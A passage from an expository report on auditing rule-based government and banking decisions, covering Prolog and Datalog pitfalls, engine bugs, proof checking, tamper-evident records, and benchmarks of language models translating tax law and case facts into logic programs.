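A correct summary can also leave out why the system checked something. In *VADAOrchestra* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans an investigation and Vadalog does the reasoning. In the paper's example, an analyst asks about a bank's largest loans and credit lines. Those to two borrowers equal 14.375% and 16.375% of the bank's capital, each below the 25% limit. The system finds that one fund controls both borrowers, so it combines the two figures to get 30.75% and reports a breach. It looked for a common owner because the language model had identified similarities between the two companies' profiles, but the short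 answer to the analyst doesn't mention this. An analyst who knew might ask whether the system had missed other borrowers that share an owner but have less similar profiles.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports the best-known experiment with professional readers. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system, which offered three types of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification giving the reasons behind them, and a strategy explanation describing the overall approach. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

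This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that readers want reasons as well as steps. But the experiment measured whether the auditors accepted the advice, and a good explanation of bad advice should make people less likely to accept it. Ye and Johnson expected their results to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation can also do the most harm in those fields, because readers have few other ways to notice a mistake.

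According to *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* (2025), the evidence is still inconclusive on whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate. The paper covers tasks with a right answer, such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan. Most studies in this area test explanations that show how much each feature, such as income, influenced a learned model.

An explanation from a proof gives the reader more to check. Someone told that income counted heavily against an applicant can't easily tell whether that is wrong, but Alma's owner knows whether Birk still owns 25% of Corda. The case officer doesn't know, and may find the same explanation convincing just because it is clear and the sums add up. These explanations therefore probably help applicants find wrong facts more than they help officials, though this needs testing.

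An agency could run such a test on its own staff. It would take old files and plant errors in some of them, such as an outdated shareholding, a company confused with another of the same name, or a headcount that includes a company the firm doesn't control. One group of officers would see only the proposed decision, a second would also see the full proof, and a third would see the decision with the short explanation. The agency would then count how many planted errors each group found and how many correct decisions it wrongly rejected. It should also ask the officers how confident they were. If the short explanation raised officers' confidence but not the number of errors they found, the agency would need to change the explanation or stop counting the officers' review as a safeguard.

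## Auditing a decision: what can be checked and what is guaranteed

Officers can read a clear explanation and still miss a mistake, so the agency also needs an audit that doesn't depend on their judgement. The auditor checks several things separately, because a reasoning trail can pass one test and fail another. The agency can guarantee each of the first five claims in the table if it meets the condition beside it, but no reasoning trail guarantees the last three.

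| Claim | What it depends on | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The trail is faithful | The engine writes the trail during the run that decides the case | Replay the case and compare the steps as well as the result |
| The conclusion follows from the facts and rules | The engine is sound | Check each step of the proof with an independent program |
| The engine missed no applicable rule | The search finished, and the engine tried every rule | Run the case on a second engine |
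| Replay gives the same result | The agency kept the facts, rules, software, settings and date, and the engine doesn't behave randomly | Replay a random sample |
| Nobody has altered the record | Someone outside the agency holds a fingerprint of it | Recompute the fingerprint |
| The facts are true | Nothing in the trail | Compare the facts with their sources |
| The rules state the law | Nothing in the trail | Have lawyers review the rules and test them on decided cases |
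| The outcome is fair | Nothing in the trail | Compare results across many cases and judge the scheme itself |

Alma's refusal is sound if every step is correct. Dorn's approval also requires a complete search, because the approval relies on the condition `not excluded(dorn)`. If the engine fails to find a rule that excludes Dorn, this condition succeeds and the engine approves a firm it should refuse.

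An outcome can be unfair even when the facts are true and the rules match the scheme. Alma's group can still get a grant through Birk, while a single firm with 53 employees gets nothing. An auditor can use the trails to count such cases, but not to decide whether the scheme should allow them.

### Where Prolog departs from logic

The order of rules and conditions makes no difference in logic, but it matters in Prolog because Prolog uses depth-first search. *The Witness Properties and the Semantics of the Prolog Cut* notes that this makes it hard to fit Prolog into the standard account of what a logic program means. Five features can lead to results that a lawyer reading the rules would not expect.

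The cut, written as an exclamation mark, tells Prolog to stop looking for alternatives. Suppose that small firms get 5,000 euros and other firms get nothing:

```
grant(X, 5000) :- small(X), !.
grant(X, 0).
```

If an officer asks how much Dorn gets, Prolog finds 5,000, and the cut discards the second line. If the officer asks whether Dorn's grant is 0, the first line doesn't match the question, so Prolog never reaches the cut and uses the second line to answer "yes". Read as logic, that line means that every firm's grant is 0. *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* calls the cut one of the most criticised features of the language for this reason.

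The order of the rules can also change the result:

```
band(X, small) :- headcount(X, T), T < 50.
band(X, micro) :- headcount(X, T), T < 10.
```

Both lines apply to a firm with six employees. Prolog returns "small" first, so software that takes only the first answer misses "micro". If the lines are swapped, it gets "micro" and misses "small".

Some conditions have side effects, which means that they do something as well as being true or false:

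```
refuse(X) :- send_letter(X), ineligible(X).
refuse(X) :- ineligible(X), send_letter(X).
```

These two rules are logically equivalent. In Prolog, the first one posts a refusal letter to Dorn before checking whether Dorn is ineligible, and backtracking can't undo the posting if the check fails. Software that speeds up programs can also remove actions that should happen. *Logic program specialisation through partial deduction* gives the example of simplifying `print(hello), fail` to `fail`, which is logically correct but stops the message from being printed.

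A search may also never finish:

```
linked(X, Y) :- linked(X, Z), owns(Z, Y, S).
linked(X, Y) :- owns(X, Y, S).
```

To find a link from Alma to Corda, Prolog tries the first line, which requires a link from Alma to some other company. To find that link, it tries the first line again, and this repeats until memory is full. With the lines swapped, Prolog finds Alma's direct stake at once, but a search for a link from Dorn, which owns nothing, still runs until memory is full. It is dangerous for other software to stop the search after ten seconds and record "no", because a condition such as `not linked(dorn, corda)` would then succeed because time ran out.

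The last feature concerns unification, the matching of a question with a rule. In this example, `?-` marks a question:

```
parent(X, holding(X)).
?- parent(Y, Y).
```

The first line states that every company's parent is its holding company, and the question is whether anything is its own parent. The answer should be "no", because no finite expression can equal `holding` of itself. Many Prolog systems answer "yes" because they skip the occurs check, which tests whether a variable appears inside the expression it is being matched with. The manual for SICStus, a Prolog system, describes the omission as "a conscious design decision". The check takes time at least proportional to the size of the expression, while matching without it takes constant time.

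The missing occurs check can't affect the grant program because the program contains only plain names and numbers. An auditor can search its rules for cuts and for commands that write or send something, and the agency could ban both from decision rules. According to Körner and colleagues, standard Prolog's search is deterministic, which helps auditors because a replay should follow the same path as the original run.

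### Wrong answers from Datalog engines

Plain Datalog avoids all five problems. It has no cuts, side effects or nested expressions. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and the engine always finishes. But a fast engine is a large program that rearranges the rules before running them, so it can have bugs.

These mistakes are hard to find because nobody knows in advance what a complicated program should return. Researchers therefore make a change to the program with a known effect on the answer, such as adding a redundant condition, and compare the answers before and after. Mansur, Christakis and Wüstholz (2021) tested three engines with this method and found 13 previously unknown bugs that produced wrong answers.

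Mansur, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023), in *Dependency-Aware Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines*, used a more powerful tool and found 16 more bugs in four of six engines. The developers confirmed all 16 and fixed 11. A bug in the engine Scallop came from a faulty optimisation of negated conditions, the kind of condition Dorn's approval relies on. A bug in another engine, Formulog, appeared only on some runs, because the order in which it processed the rules depended on internal values that vary between runs. An auditor who replayed a case on such an engine could get a different result even though nobody had changed anything.

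*Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* (Zhang, Wang and Rigger, 2024) tests engines by running each program as a whole and then one rule at a time, passing on the results of each rule as plain facts. The engine can't optimise across rules that it runs separately, so any difference between the two outputs points to a bug. The tests found 13 bugs that produced wrong answers, in three of the four engines. Developers had confirmed six of these bugs when the paper appeared.

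In one test, a graph had an arrow from node 0 to node 1 and another from node 1 to itself. The program should have returned every node from which one can take two steps. Both nodes qualify, but the engine CozoDB returned only node 1. In another test, a rule should have accepted only pairs whose first number was above 71, but the engine μZ accepted both (29, 29) and (80, 80). Removing any one of three other rules, all unrelated to the result, made the error disappear.

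One of the bugs was in Soufflé, the engine that stores two extra numbers with each fact so that it can rebuild proofs. Soufflé gave a wrong result only when this feature, called provenance, was switched on. An agency that decided cases with provenance off and turned it on for appeals could therefore explain a different result from the one it had issued. To avoid this, it should decide and explain each case in the same run.

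Researchers keep finding bugs in Datalog engines. Gerbers (2026), in *E Graph Based Metamorphic Testing for Datalog Engines*, reports one in FlowLog. The databases that hold the facts also have bugs. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) describes 27 previously unknown inconsistencies in MySQL, TiDB, Percona and DuckDB, although the same method found few in PostgreSQL, CockroachDB or SQLite.

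These counts don't measure how likely a particular decision is to be wrong. The testing tools deliberately generate strange programs, and many of the Soufflé bugs involved special features that the grant program doesn't use. But the grant program does rely on recursion and negation, which engines optimise heavily, and on sums.

Running every case on a second engine would catch many such bugs, but it would also raise false alarms. In *Uncovering Systematic Blind Spots in Graph Database Testing*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined eight testing methods and ran them for 12 hours on three mature graph databases. They got more than 4,000 bug reports, mostly false alarms caused by differences between the databases' query languages or matching rules. In one run, the 278 reports that remained after filtering all came from a single bug. On NeuG, a newer database, their improved tool found 19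 bugs, all of which the developers confirmed.

### A small program that checks each proof

To verify the decision in Alma's case, the auditor can check its proof. Testing the engine can't prove that it decided her case correctly. Finding a proof takes a complicated program, but a short one can check it by testing whether a rule allows each step. A system meets what *Generative Logic (2025)* and others call the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently.

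Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues wrote such a checker for Datalog, described in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*. Lean is a programming language that can also check proofs about programs written in it. They proved in Lean that their checker accepts a Datalog proof exactly when it is valid.

The rules for ownership links, in the version that follows chains from the near end, show how the checker works:

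```
linked(X, Y) :- owns(X, Y, S).
linked(X, Y) :- owns(X, Z, S), linked(Z, Y).
```

Suppose a proof derives `linked(alma, corda)` from `owns(alma, birk, 60)` and `linked(birk, corda)`. The checker looks for a rule with the same relations in the same order and finds the second rule. It sets X to `alma`, Y to `corda`, Z to `birk` and S to 60, and the rule matches the step. If a bug had put `owns(alma, corda, 30)` in the first position, Z would have to be both `corda` and `birk`, so the checker would reject the step. It also checks the proof for circular reasoning, because otherwise two statements could support each other without any facts behind them.

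On a mid-range laptop, the costs depended mainly on how the engine wrote down the proof. The graph format stores each repeated step once and lists every step after the ones it relies on:

| Test | Engine's reasoning time | Proof size as trees | Checking time for trees | Proof size as ordered graph | Checking time for ordered graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conclusion from a chain of 1,000 links | 59 s | 320 KB | 0.1 s | 320 KB | 0.1 s |
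| All 5,050 conclusions from a chain of 100 links | under 0.1 s | 53 MB | 2.7 s | 564 KB | 0.1 s |
| Rules that make trees grow exponentially | under 0.1 s | 313 MB | 16 s | 12 KB | under 0.1 s |
| 1,000 conclusions from a medical ontology | 7.8 s | 8.7 MB | 0.3 s | 4.4 MB | 0.2 s |

The engine was Nemo, and its times exclude recording the proofs, so the total time is higher than the table shows.

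The checker can't yet handle the grant program, because it doesn't support negation, sums or other calculations. In the tests, it also treated every starting statement in a proof as a recorded fact, so it would have accepted an invented shareholding. Tantow and colleagues recommend that real systems supply the facts explicitly. Their work also doesn't cover whether the engine read the facts and rules correctly from its input files, so the checker won't detect a problem if a file stores 60% as 0.6.

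A valid proof doesn't show that the engine found every conclusion. Tantow and colleagues built a second check for missing conclusions. It goes through every way of meeting each rule's conditions and tests whether the resulting conclusion is among the engine's results. They describe it as a first version that isn't yet efficient enough for large sets of results.

Starting the checker may take up most of the time needed to check a small proof. *count-catcher (2026)* is a Lean checker for another kind of program, which counts the solutions of a logical formula. Lean's start-up accounted for most of the running time when the certificates, which are the files with the evidence to check, were no larger than 100 MB. The proof of a grant decision is only a few kilobytes, so an agency should check thousands in one batch.

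*A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean (2026)* instead writes the Datalog rules in Lean, which accepts a conclusion only with a proof. An agency using this approach would have to keep its rules in Lean, which few lawyers could read.

Until a verified checker supports sums, the auditor could have someone write an ordinary one for the 11-line records described earlier. It would look up each fact, match each step with a rule, and recalculate 30 + 25 and 20 + 18 + 15. This checker would be unproven, but an engine bug would get past it only if the checker had a matching bug. Its author should therefore not reuse any of the engine's code. *Generative Logic* uses a verifier that shares no code with the system that finds the proofs, and it also exports the proofs to Lean.

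### Auditing a year of grant decisions

Suppose the agency made 20,000 decisions last year. The auditor first copies everything that could affect a result: the rules, the facts as the system held them on each decision date, the engine and its settings. The settings matter because some of the Soufflé bugs appeared only in one execution mode. If a rule refers to "today", the auditor must also set the date back to the day of the decision, or the replay may apply a clause that was not yet in force.

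The auditor then draws 300 decisions at random and replays them. If 1% of all decisions failed to replay correctly, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain no failures is:

```
(1 − 0.01)^300 = 0.049
```

Suppose an auditor replays a random sample of 300 out of 20,000 decisions. If 1% of the decisions would fail, the chance that all 300 replays match is just under 5%. So if all 300 match, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the decisions would fail. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600 replays. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 200 faulty decisions among the 20,000.

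The calculation requires 300 separately chosen decisions. Checking ten facts in each of 30 files would not be equivalent, because one faulty register extract could make all ten facts in a file wrong.

The 1% limit covers only mistakes that make the replay differ from the original. Replay repeats the mistake in Dorn's approval, where the record of a tax debt was missing, and the mistake in a wrong rule such as Robodebt's. It will usually repeat an engine bug too. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared pairs of differently worded queries that should have the same answer. In 5% to 34% of the comparable pairs, the database turned both queries into the same series of operations, so a bug in those operations would have given both the same wrong answer.

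To find false facts, the auditor picks some facts, giving priority to those that could reverse a decision, and traces them back to their source. For Birk's 25% stake, the auditor checks what the company register itself showed on the day of the decision, because the agency's copy may contain a loading error. To find missing facts, the auditor has to start from the source's records. Dorn's file lists no tax debt to trace, so the auditor gets a list of debts from the tax office and looks for any that the agency doesn't have.

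Boundary cases test the rules. Someone who has read the scheme but not the program should write down the expected results, and the auditor then runs the cases on the frozen system. For the original grant program, the comparison might look like this:

| Invented case | Expected result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| 49 employees | Approve | Approve |
| 50 employees | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30 employees, plus 30 at a company of which the firm owns exactly 50% | Approve | Approve |
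| A tax debt of exactly 10,000 euros | Approve | Approve |
| Two tax debts of 6,000 euros each | Unclear, so ask a lawyer | Approve |
| Alma's group, but with no staff record for Corda | Send to a person | Approve, with 38 employees |
| A firm with no subsidiaries and no staff record | Send to a person | No result |

The program handles the numerical limits correctly, but the last two rows show a problem that would not appear in any proof. The program adds up only the staff numbers it has, so a missing record for Corda counts as zero employees and Alma gets the grant. The agency's completeness check would catch this if the employment register reported that its data was incomplete.

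### What 450 planted errors tested

Finally, the auditor can plant errors in a copy of the records and count how many the agency's checks catch. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, did this with a system that recommends tests and care for patients who may have dengue, malaria or influenza. They took 30 patients and assessed each for all three diseases, which gave 90 trails. They then planted five kinds of error in each trail, one at a time, for a total of 450:

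- a step with no facts behind it
- a false statement about the patient
- a rule that doesn't exist
- a source file that doesn't exist
- a recommendation that isn't in the approved list

The validator caught all 450 errors and accepted all 90 unaltered trails. The unaltered trails were an important part of the test because a validator that rejected everything would also have caught every error.

This is good evidence that the validator detects these five kinds of error. But it needs only a lookup to find a nonexistent rule or file, and it checks whether a source file exists, not whether its contents support the statement. It finds false statements about patients by comparing each trail with a stored copy of the system's output, so if the copy is wrong, a trail that matches it still passes. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover combinations of errors, mistakes in linking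 the source data to medical terms, or medical correctness. The trails are also incomplete as proofs, because some steps list at most eight findings and one leaves out a numerical condition that the program tested.

The same study shows why an auditor should also replay cases with altered inputs. When the researchers treated partly recorded or inactive evidence as missing, the recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 trails. In ten of these, the advice to seek urgent review disappeared. Replaying the rules reproduced every change and traced it to partly recorded evidence now treated as missing. Checking only that the trails were well formed would not have revealed the changes, because both the original and altered versions would have passed.

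For the grant agency, the most useful planted errors are plausible ones. The auditor could change Birk's stake from 25% to 20% in a test copy of the register extract, swap two companies with the same name, or delete a tax debt, and then run the whole process from loading the data to drafting the letter. The agency would learn more from finding that nothing catches the deleted debt than from catching many references to nonexistent rules. Even if the process catches every planted error, it may still miss kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

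### Showing that nobody altered the record

All these tests assume that nobody has changed the records since the system wrote them. An official might change a stored fact to hide a wrongful refusal. The clinical system does not yet protect against this, but there is a well-established method for doing so.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, its hash. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash. In a hash chain, each new hash also covers the previous one:

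```
h1 = hash(record 1)
h2 = hash(h1 + record 2)
h3 = hash(h2 + record 3)
```

If record 1 is Alma's refusal and someone later changes the 25% in it to 35%, the auditor's recalculated h1 won't match the stored one, and neither will h2 or h3. However, a person who controls the whole chain could alter the record and recompute every later hash. The agency should therefore send the latest hash, which covers all earlier records, to someone outside, such as the auditor, every day. To correct a record, the agency should add a new one and leave the old one in place.

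A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a record. The agency signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that record. If several officers share the key or somebody steals it, the signature doesn't reveal who used it. The signature also doesn't prove the date, because the signer can set the clock. The agency may need an outside service to confirm the time.

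Neither method shows that a record was correct when it entered the chain. If the loader confused the two companies called Birk, the chain preserves the mistake. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) proposes software that rejects any claim without a link to evidence, unless someone marks the claim as an assumption. Moghaddam warns that these links don't guarantee correctness either.

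An unbroken chain can also leave out entire decisions. If an officer sends a refusal by hand without recording it, the sequence still has no gap, and the auditor would find the refusal only by comparing the letters sent with the records in the chain. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a rule for AI agents that would also help here: no lasting change may take effect without a record. The agency could apply this rule by having its letter software block each decision until the reasoning trail is in the chain.

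## Using language models to write the facts and rules

An audit starts from facts and rules already written in a formal language, but much of what an agency learns about a case arrives as ordinary text in letters, contracts and shareholder agreements. A language model can turn such text into formal facts within seconds, and it can draft rules from a statute. The logic engine still draws the conclusion. However, the model's mistakes in writing the facts or rules can change the decision, unlike mistakes it makes when only rewording a finished proof.

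### Where the mistakes enter

Suppose Corda's shareholder agreement contains the sentence "Birk shall hold one quarter of the shares on completion of the sale". A language model translates it as `owns(birk, corda, 25)`, but the sale never went through. The engine therefore counts Corda's staff and refuses Alma the grant. Every step of the proof is valid, and the reasoning trail faithfully records how the system reached the decision. The translation error, a mismatch between the text and the fact meant to represent it, happened before the proof began.

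Small error rates add up over a case. If a case needs twelve facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve are right is:

```
0.99^12 = 0.886
```

About 11% of cases, or some 2,270 of the agency's 20,000 decisions a year, would therefore contain at least one wrong fact. Some of these decisions would still be right, since Alma's headcount could be too high by three without changing the result. Mistakes may also cluster in fewer cases, because one badly scanned contract can make several facts wrong. But for all twelve facts to be right in 99% of cases, the model would have to get 99.92% of facts right.

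A mistake in a rule affects every case the rule applies to, as in Robodebt, but lawyers can check the rule once, before the system is used. Facts are new in each case, so the agency has to keep checking them.

### A hundred tax returns

Most evidence on how well this works comes from SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, a set of 376 invented cases about nine sections of the US tax code. In 100 of them the task is to calculate a person's tax, and in the other 276 it is to decide whether a statement about the case follows from the law. Researchers translated all the sections and cases into Prolog by hand, so the correct answers are known. They also edited the sections to remove ambiguity, so SARA doesn't test how well a model handles ambiguity, which is the hardest part of encoding a law. Another limit, according to *OpenExempt*, is that the cases are a fixed set written by hand.

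*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compares three designs on the 100 calculations. In the first, the model reads the law and the case and answers directly. In the second, it translates both into a Prolog program, which the engine runs. In the third, the engine already has the hand-written rules, and the model only has to write the facts of the case. The researchers give it the five most similar cases, with their hand-written translations, as examples. An answer counts as right only if it matches the correct tax to the dollar. If a program fails to run properly or takes more than ten seconds, the case counts as unanswered.

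The researchers also estimated what the mistakes would cost a company that offered the service and paid for its own errors:

```
cost of one case =
    the amount overstated          if the answer is too high
    20% of the amount understated  if the answer is too low by more than
                                   $5,000 and more than 10% of the tax owed
    $270                           if the system gives no answer
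    0                              otherwise
```

The 20% is the US penalty for substantially understating tax owed, and the $270 is the tax authority's estimate of what an average American spends on filing. The average over the 100 cases is the break-even price, the least the company could charge without losing money.

| System | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
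| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 writes facts for hand-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, but two runs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1 writes facts for hand-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| Every case goes to a person | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |

When GPT-5 wrote the whole program, 66 of its programs produced an answer, and 13 of those answers were wrong. The fact that a program runs is therefore weak evidence that the translation is right. The design was still cheaper than direct answering, because an unanswered case costs $270 while a wrong answer can cost thousands.

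GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 made almost the same number of mistakes with the hand-written rules, but GPT-4.1's price is nearly 16 times GPT-5's. In both rows, the five unanswered cases add 5 × 270 / 100 = 13.50 dollars to the price. GPT-5's nine wrong answers add another 2.28 dollars, while GPT-4.1's eight add 234.49 dollars, or about 23,400 dollars over all 100 cases. A few large errors can therefore decide whether such a system is worth using. They also make the prices uncertain, with a margin of error of plus or minus 342 dollars for GPT-4.1 and 10 dollars for GPT-5.

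The paper's text gives the 15.78-dollar figure for the version in which two runs must agree, but the results table lists it for a single run. The table must be right, because the ten unanswered cases in the two-run version would alone bring its average cost to 27 dollars per case.

The best design also needs the most preparation, because somebody has to translate the law and a collection of sample cases by hand before the model can start. For the grant scheme, this would be a modest job because the agency needs approved rules anyway.

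Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to write both the facts and the rules. Their benchmark, *DeonticBench*, has 6,232 tasks covering tax (SARA), airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. The best result on the 35 tax calculations they selected as hardest was 44.4%. They also classified the errors in hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed at every attempt. In the tax calculations, when the models had no examples to follow, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, and 35% were wrong rules. In housing law, more than 90% were wrong rules. With baggage fees, the models mostly chose the right rule and facts but got the calculation wrong. An agency should therefore find out which errors occur in its own cases before it decides what its staff should check.

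### Changing the numbers in the law

SARA has been public since 2020, so a model may have seen its cases and answers in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a quiz in which models had to pick SARA's original wording from a list of close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%.

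The researchers then changed the numbers in the law, in the cases or in both, and worked out the new answers with Prolog. For questions without arithmetic, they only reworded the cases. They compared direct answering with a design in which the model writes the facts and the engine applies hand-written rules. The table averages their published scores for twelve models, using the version with both sets of numbers changed:

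| Task | Direct, original | Direct, altered | With Prolog, original | With Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the tax | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes-or-no question with arithmetic | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Yes-or-no question without arithmetic | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

Direct answering lost much more accuracy than the Prolog design when the numbers changed. Memorization of the original cases could explain this, but the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. In addition, the false statements in the altered yes-or-no questions give amounts only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax, so a small arithmetic error could lead to the wrong answer.

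The Prolog design wasn't stable for every model either. When only the law changed, o4-mini's score on the calculations fell from 85% to 69%. The case descriptions were the same and the engine had the new rules, so o4-mini's accuracy should have stayed about the same. Kordjamshidi and colleagues don't explain the drop.

On yes-or-no questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, all twelve models did better when they answered directly, probably because facts written for the engine have to use exactly the same terms as the rules. If a rule uses `child(X, Y)` and the model writes `son(X, Y)`, the engine finds no match and infers that there is no child. An agency could reduce these mismatches by giving the model a fixed list of permitted terms and rejecting any fact that uses another.

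The two papers give different figures for GPT-5 with hand-written rules. Kordjamshidi and colleagues quote 50 right and 2 wrong from the earlier study by Jurayj and colleagues, but that study's table gives those results for a stricter variant, which accepted an answer only if the second and third designs agreed on it.

### When the case contradicts itself

Real files also contain contradictory statements. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted such statements into SARA cases and asked six models for the tax. In one case, Alice earned 39,212 dollars and filed separately from her husband. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated a tax of 6,621 dollars. The researchers then added a sentence saying the couple filed jointly, and the model gave the same answer without mentioning the conflict.

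This was typical. The four most accurate models gave an answer within 10% of the original tax in 63% to 76% of the 108 contradictory cases, and declined to answer in at most 15%. But when the researchers asked the same models only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models reported 75% to 83% of the contradictions. To see whether this check could prevent unsafe answers, the researchers ran it on every case and withheld the answer if the model reported a contradiction. Across all six models, the system withheld 70% to 83% of the answers it should have withheld, and accuracy on the normal cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

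The check works best on plain contradictions. The four most accurate models caught at least 94% of conflicts about filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. GPT-5.2 caught 6% of the latter. Some conflicts about dependants aren't strict contradictions, because a child counts as a dependant only under certain conditions.

Sadowski and Chudziak didn't test a logic engine, but an engine wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If the model writes down both filing statuses, Prolog may simply use whichever it finds first. The agency can add a rule that detects the conflict:

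```
conflict(X, Y) :- files(X, Y, jointly), files(X, Y, separately).
```

This rule is useless if the model identifies both statements but records only one, so the consistency check has to cover the original text as well as the extracted facts.

The study also shows that direct answering has improved. Qwen3.7-Plus got within 1% of the correct tax in 90% of the 91 normal cases. This standard is looser than an exact match, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 76 out of 100. Models stronger than any in these experiments are now available and probably make fewer mistakes of every kind described here. But their direct answers still don't come with a proof that an auditor can check.

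### VADAOrchestra: a model that plans the investigation

A language model can also choose which questions the engine should answer. Baldazzi and colleagues built VADAOrchestra for investigations whose steps depend on what earlier steps find. In the example described earlier, it discovers that one fund controls two borrowers of a commercial bank, Bank Gamma. The bank's exposures to them (the amounts it has lent or committed) together exceed the limit of 25% of its capital. The system gets there in five steps:

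1. The language model chooses from a list of ready-made tools, most of which are fixed programs in Vadalog, the Bank of Italy's engine. It picks one that calculates exposures.
2. The system adds any other tools that this one needs, here those that fetch loans and credit lines, and Vadalog runs them all.
3. The results include large exposures to two companies, DeepLogic and NeuralLinker. The model writes a rule that compares each exposure with the limit, and neither exceeds it.
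4. The model finds the two companies' profiles similar, so it calls tools that trace their owners. One fund controls both.
5. The model writes a rule that adds up the exposures by owner, which gives 30.75% of capital for the fund.

Each time the language model uses a Vadalog tool or writes a rule, the system records that step as a line in a Vadalog program. This program is the trace, and anyone who runs it on the same data gets the same results without using the language model.

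Baldazzi and colleagues tested the system on 278 questions about an anonymised graph from a large European central bank. They compared it with a language model that had the same tools but no enforced order of steps and no ability to write rules:

| Language model | VADAOrchestra, exact match | Tools only, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 58% |

The difference with GPT-4o is about six questions. A second language model, which also accepted correct answers that were worded differently, marked 78% of VADAOrchestra's answers correct and 77% of the simpler system's. VADAOrchestra did worse with the smaller Llama model, mainly because Llama wrote rules with valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

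VADAOrchestra's advantage was clearer on a second set of questions, some of which required counting up to 1,000 items. As the researchers included harder questions, the simpler system's exact-match score fell from about 70% to 55%, while VADAOrchestra's never fell below 63%. This makes sense because Vadalog can reliably count a thousand items, which language models often fail to do.

### What the trace of an investigation can't show

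Baldazzi and colleagues claim that the trace makes the whole process auditable, and it does let an auditor check every recorded step, including the sum that produced 30.75%. But even by the more generous measure, more than a fifth of the answers with GPT-4o were wrong, and those answers had traces too. The system checks only the syntax of the rules the model writes, so a rule with the wrong meaning still runs, appears in the trace and gives the same wrong result on every replay.

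The trace also doesn't record why the model chose its steps. In the published example, the trace goes straight from the first check of the limit to the owners of NeuralLinker and DeepLogic, and leaves out the similar profiles that made the model look there. The agency could ask the model for its reasons and store them, but the paper cites research showing that language models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer.

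The most serious gap is what the model never examined. Suppose another fund controls two of Bank Gamma's borrowers, a shipping company and a hotel chain, each with an exposure of 13% of capital. Their combined exposure of 26% breaks the limit. Their profiles have little in common, so the model might never look up their owners. Every line of the trace would still be correct, and the replay would match. When there are many results, the model receives only statistics and a selection of records, which may leave out these borrowers.

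Running the trace on next year's data wouldn't help much either. The lines that look up owners contain the names NeuralLinker and DeepLogic, so they would check the same two companies again.

For a limit that always applies, the central bank should write the check as a permanent rule:

```
group_exposure(F, T) :- ultimate_controller(F, B), exposure(B, E), T = sum(E).
breach(F)            :- group_exposure(F, T), capital(C), T > 0.25 * C.
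```

These two lines add up the exposures for every fund or company that controls a borrower, whatever the borrowers' profiles look like. If the ownership data is complete, they find both breaches. The language model is more useful for questions nobody thought of in advance. For those, the bank should also store the model's input at each step and list the borrowers whose owners the model didn't check.

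### A conflict in the US tax code

Language models can also help people find defects in the law itself. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts part of the profit when people sell their home. The limit is 250,000 dollars for one person and up to 500,000 for a married couple. People who have to move before meeting the two-year requirements, for example because of a new job, get a proportion of "the dollar limitation… whichever is applicable".

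In the test case, a husband has owned and lived in a house for years. His wife moves in when they marry, and they sell it 12 months later because her job has moved. If each spouse has a separate limit, he gets the full $250,000 and she gets half, for a total of $375,000. If the couple has one joint limit, they get half of $500,000, or $250,000. The section doesn't settle which reading applies.

GPT-4o found this conflict with only one of three prompts, the one that pointed to the words "whichever is applicable". The researchers then had it translate the section into Prolog. The result contained four errors:

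- It included only the reading with separate limits.
- It reduced the exemption according to how long someone had lived in the house, when the law uses the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exemption even for people who met the full two-year requirement.
- It let one spouse's history count for both.

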